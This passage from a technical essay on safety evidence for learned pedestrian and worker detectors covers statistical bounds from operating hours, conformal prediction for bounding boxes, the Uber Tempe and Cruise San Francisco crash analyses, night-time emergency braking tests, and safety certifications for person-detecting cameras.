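The most direct evidence for a low hourly failure rate is a long period of operation without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So after *T* hours with no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*T*.

To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, a team needs 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years of continuous operation for one installation, or about four months for a hundred. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Somebody also has to notice every failure. If the detector misses a worker who happens to step back in time, the miss goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person records it.

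Operating hours are evidence of a detector's safety only if the conditions resemble those of later use. An hour in an empty hall provides almost no evidence about how often the detector misses people. Retraining the detector also makes it hard to use the hours already collected as evidence for the new version.

Testing a finished vehicle as a black box would take a large fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap". They propose measuring the components separately and calculating the result from those measurements. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. Their Bayesian method turns these counts into estimated miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The estimate for the sensor with no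 misses is lower than the 95% limit of about 3/1,000 because it is an average over the rates that remain plausible.

If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so the calculation reduces the data needed by 99%.

Those savings depend on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis because the sensors work on different principles. Suppose all three sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because the pedestrian is behind a parked van until the last moment. That alone makes the failure rate nine times as high as calculated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the test would probably not reveal the error.

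### Conformal prediction for boxes

Conformal prediction gives a more modest guarantee and needs far less data. A team runs a finished detector on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled images not used for training, and adjusts the detector's output until the errors on those images are rare enough. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) adjust three settings: the confidence threshold, a margin added around each box, and the number of classes listed for each object. They choose the threshold first because it determines which boxes the other two apply to.

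The margin is the easiest to follow. Suppose a team has 999 calibration images, each with one runway, and wants the enlarged box to contain the whole runway at least 95% of the time. The rule adds one imaginary failure for the next, unseen image and requires that

(failures on the calibration images + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.05

The team can accept at most 49 failures, where a failure is a runway that extends outside its box. If a margin of 4 pixels leaves 80 failures and a margin of 6 pixels leaves 49, the team chooses 6 pixels. The expected failure rate on a new image is then at most 5%.

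The guarantee holds for any detector and any number of calibration images, as long as the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same source. The training images may come from elsewhere, so the method also works with weights that somebody else trained. Andéol and colleagues tested it in what they describe as the first large benchmark of conformal object detection. They report that the experiments confirmed the method's validity and showed trade-offs between possible definitions of an error. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the approach to landing aircraft and adds a conformal version of mAP.

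The 5% is an average over all new images. Suppose one approach in ten takes place at dusk and the rest in daylight. If a detector's boxes fail on half of the dusk approaches and none of the daylight ones, its overall failure rate is 5% and it meets the guarantee, but a pilot landing at dusk has a 50% chance of a bad box. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a team whose set happens to be easy may choose a margin that is too small.

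Video can easily violate the assumption that images are independent. A thousand frames from ten landings are closer to ten independent cases than to a thousand, because the runway, weather and light hardly change within one landing. A new airport or camera violates the assumption that the images come from the same source.

The method also handles missed objects poorly. Its theory requires errors to disappear at the most cautious setting. A large enough margin around a box always achieves this, but if the detector puts no box near a pedestrian, the margin would have to stretch another object's box across the picture. A team can instead define the error for the confidence threshold as returning too few boxes, but the detector can return enough boxes and still miss a pedestrian.

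A team can protect a particular group by calibrating on that group alone. It then has to apply the most cautious group's settings to everybody, because the car cannot identify the group of a person it fails to detect. The number of images limits how low a failure rate the team can promise. For an expected failure rate of 0.1% among construction workers, the team needs at least 999 independent images of them, and with exactly 999 the rule allows no failures on those images.

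## What accidents, road tests and engineers report

A proof or a conformal guarantee covers only the kinds of error somebody defined beforehand. Accident investigators start from the harm and work backwards, so they sometimes find design faults nobody had thought to test for.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a human operator at the wheel. It carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

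### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using those positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, about 107 metres away |
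| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated as a new object with no history and unknown speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | History lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | History restarted |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between static and along the next lane | History lost at every change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | History lost |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | History restarted |
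| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | History lost; the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | History lost; too late to steer, and the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

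The sensors detected an object for the whole 5.6 seconds, so a count of missed objects would not include this case. The detector's classification kept changing and was never correct. A person pushing a bicycle is hard to classify, and Salay and Czarnecki use nearly the same example to argue that a network should output every class it cannot rule out.

The NTSB explains in its report that the software could identify pedestrians but did not assign the goal of crossing the road to anyone away from a crosswalk. Her location therefore affected her predicted path, not her class, although one sentence in the report suggests that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. A correct class would have helped only if it had lasted long enough for the software to work out her direction from her movement.

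### How much the surrounding design mattered

According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres. If the software had kept the positions recorded since the first lidar detection, they would probably have shown something moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified it. The National Academies describe a similar case, in which a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, until it can.

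Uber introduced the one-second delay deliberately because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The software delayed braking whenever avoiding a collision required braking beyond its limits. During that second, it rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm sounded until the second had passed. The software then braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. By definition, braking within the limits was not enough in an emergency, and a second later the car would be even closer, so the software would never brake hard unless the hazard moved away by itself.

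Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking within the limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at 50 to 56 km/h, because the braking force could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 km/h. The police estimated that the tyres and road allowed an average deceleration of 9 m/s². At that rate, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the distance it covered while the brakes took effect, and it had 22 metres available.

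The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have served as a second channel, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the situation on a track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of the benefit therefore came from braking immediately and hard rather than from detecting her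 earlier.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads and for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, although it checked the videos only occasionally. If a safety case relies on a person as the second channel, it needs a measurement of how often that person is watching.

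Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history, expect people to cross anywhere and brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This result is weak evidence of general improvement because the developers already knew the case, much as a detector's score on its training images is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

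### Losing track of a pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the firm's report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents. The main steps were:

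1. The taxi tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, until a Nissan in the next lane hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did.
2. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the taxi's classification and tracking became intermittent.
3. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The taxi sent a brake command half a second later, because something unidentified occupied the space ahead. It hit her at 30 km/h.
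4. To work out where the impact had occurred, the software used the object's last tracked position. The lidars could see only her raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she had hit the side of the taxi.
5. After a frontal collision the taxi would have made an emergency stop. After a side collision it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already there, but an error in the map hid this, so it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping.
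6. The wheels began to turn at different rates because of the person underneath. The software recognised a fault in the taxi's motion and stopped it.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so this was largely a case of functional insufficiency. It also concluded that the unstable classification did not cause the dragging, because the software responded to hitting a pedestrian as it would to hitting any other non-vehicle object. The wrong position estimate did contribute. Raising mAP might not have helped, but testing position accuracy for people very close to the bumper could have exposed the weakness. Although a side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, the software never classified or tracked them after the impact.

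Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment she landed in the lane would have narrowly prevented contact. Koopman emphasises this result and argues that the taxi should have recognised the danger even earlier. In its summary, however, Exponent states that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, since reacting then would have given the taxi two more seconds. Exponent argues more convincingly that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people need at least a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

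In both Tempe and San Francisco, the software lost information it already had. A designer can require the software to keep an object's last position and speed when the class changes or the detections stop, and to treat that space as occupied until the sensors show it is clear. The same remedy applies to the collapsed worker beside the robot arm. Koopman would also have required a remote operator's approval before the taxi moved again. The drawback is more stationary taxis, and San Francisco was already complaining that Cruise's cars blocked traffic and emergency crews.

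Cruise described this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles (eight million kilometres). If injuries occur independently at a constant rate, one injury in that distance is compatible with a rate from one per 1.4 million kilometres to one per 300 million. Distance is also a poor measure of exposure here. To judge the tracking, we would need to know how often the software lost a nearby pedestrian and no harm resulted, which accident reports do not record.

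Outsiders cannot check much of the design. Exponent's published analysis is redacted to protect business information, and the titles of seven of its nine tables are missing. Smith (2024) adds that the law firm's report does not cover internal discussions at General Motors, Cruise's majority owner.

### What staff told the investigators

Interviews from the two investigations show how information can fail to reach the people who write a detector's requirements. Uber's test operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this with moving dummies, and its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet the goals the software could assign to pedestrians did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. If the lifecycle had worked as intended, the hazard analysis would have turned what the trainers knew into a requirement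 for path prediction, with data and tests to match.

At Cruise, Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. According to Koopman, staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a collision. Although the exact sequence was rare, a requirement can cover the broader case of a tracked person who disappears close to the car, including people who fall, crouch or step behind something.

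Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but at least one interviewee said staff abandoned it that night because it required too much manual work. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved, but the company's leaders did not receive this information promptly. Notes from an internal review record that a remote assistant could "see and hear the bumps". Cruise did not collect that account until more than a week later, and the law firm could not verify it. Plans for monitoring a detector in service depend on developers receiving such observations quickly.

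These interviews followed serious accidents at two companies, and the law firm asked about disclosure to regulators, not about how data or monitors were specified. The interviews show how practice can depart from the written process, but not how often it does.

### Braking for a dummy by day and at night

Track tests can repeat the same situation under controlled conditions. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, drove four production cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or, like a road worker, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night the cars used low beams and there were no street lights. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

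| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord, 2024 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry, 2025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu, 2025 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Total out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

This is a clear improvement on 2019, when earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. The totals also suggest that high-visibility clothing helps slightly, but they hide the Accord's failure to brake at all for the reflective dummy at night. SMIRK's average miss rate similarly hid its poor performance on the construction worker.

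The Accord's result alone is weak evidence. It braked in three of the five night runs with ordinary clothes, but if clothing made no difference, all three would still fall in that group by chance about one time in twelve. Other tests support the result, however. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models at the same speed, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, a Mazda CX-5 in 88% and a Subaru Forester in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy in black with reflective strips placed to make human movement easier to recognise. With street lighting, the Honda did slow somewhat for a dummy dressed only in black.

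Nobody can tell from the track tests whether the network failed to detect the dummy or a later step rejected the detection. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or the algorithms too brittle. When the dummy wore black on an unlit road, switching from low to high beams increased the Mazda's speed reduction from 30% to 68% and the Honda's from zero to 40%. A team that states its operating domain as "night" should therefore also specify the headlights and street lighting.

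In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver every time but never applied emergency braking. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, as the procedure required, and regenerative braking slowed the car. It cleared the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. The daytime total of 18 avoided collisions therefore includes three that depended on the driver's response to the warning.

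The Camry avoided the dummy in all 20 runs, but with so few runs, its true failure rate under these conditions could still be as high as 14%. The results may also not apply to other models or tests. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* rated the 2022 Accord "advanced", one step below the top rating, although AAA tested a later model of the Accord.

Crash statistics cover far more situations than a track test. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) cites earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes with pedestrian automatic emergency braking, but a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. Detector designers should therefore set separate limits for ordinary and reflective clothing in the dark, and test the complete vehicle against both.

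### Person detectors with a certificate

Invanta states in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor, which uses a learned person detector to stop a machine when someone enters a dangerous zone, meets safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four levels, under EN 61508. The company calls it the first camera sensor of its kind to be certified. However, Fraunhofer IKS states in its white paper on the factory hall that technical and legal challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments.

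For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the target that Kurzidem and colleagues set for their robot arm. This figure applies to random hardware failures, but for design errors, including those in software, the standard prescribes development methods instead of setting a failure rate. A SIL 1 certificate therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown that the network misses people less than once in 100,000 hours.

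Certificates for similar products can cover different things. LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified* announces that BG BAU, the German accident insurer for the construction industry, certified a person-detecting camera for work machines in March 2025. BG BAU used its own test principles, GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. Passing such a test is not the same as achieving a SIL. For another camera, LUIS Technology lists a safe start-up, dirt detection, a safety controller and communication to ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262. Because the ASIL rating is for the communication, it supports a claim that a warning will arrive intact, but not that the network will detect the person.

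A machine builder who wants to rely on such a camera should ask for the certificate and the safety manual, and check which function the level applies to. The documents should also state the lighting, distances, clothing and postures covered, how quickly the machine stops, and whether another sensor shares the task. Without those details, the builder cannot tell whether the certificate covers a worker in reflective clothing at night or one who has collapsed beside the machine.
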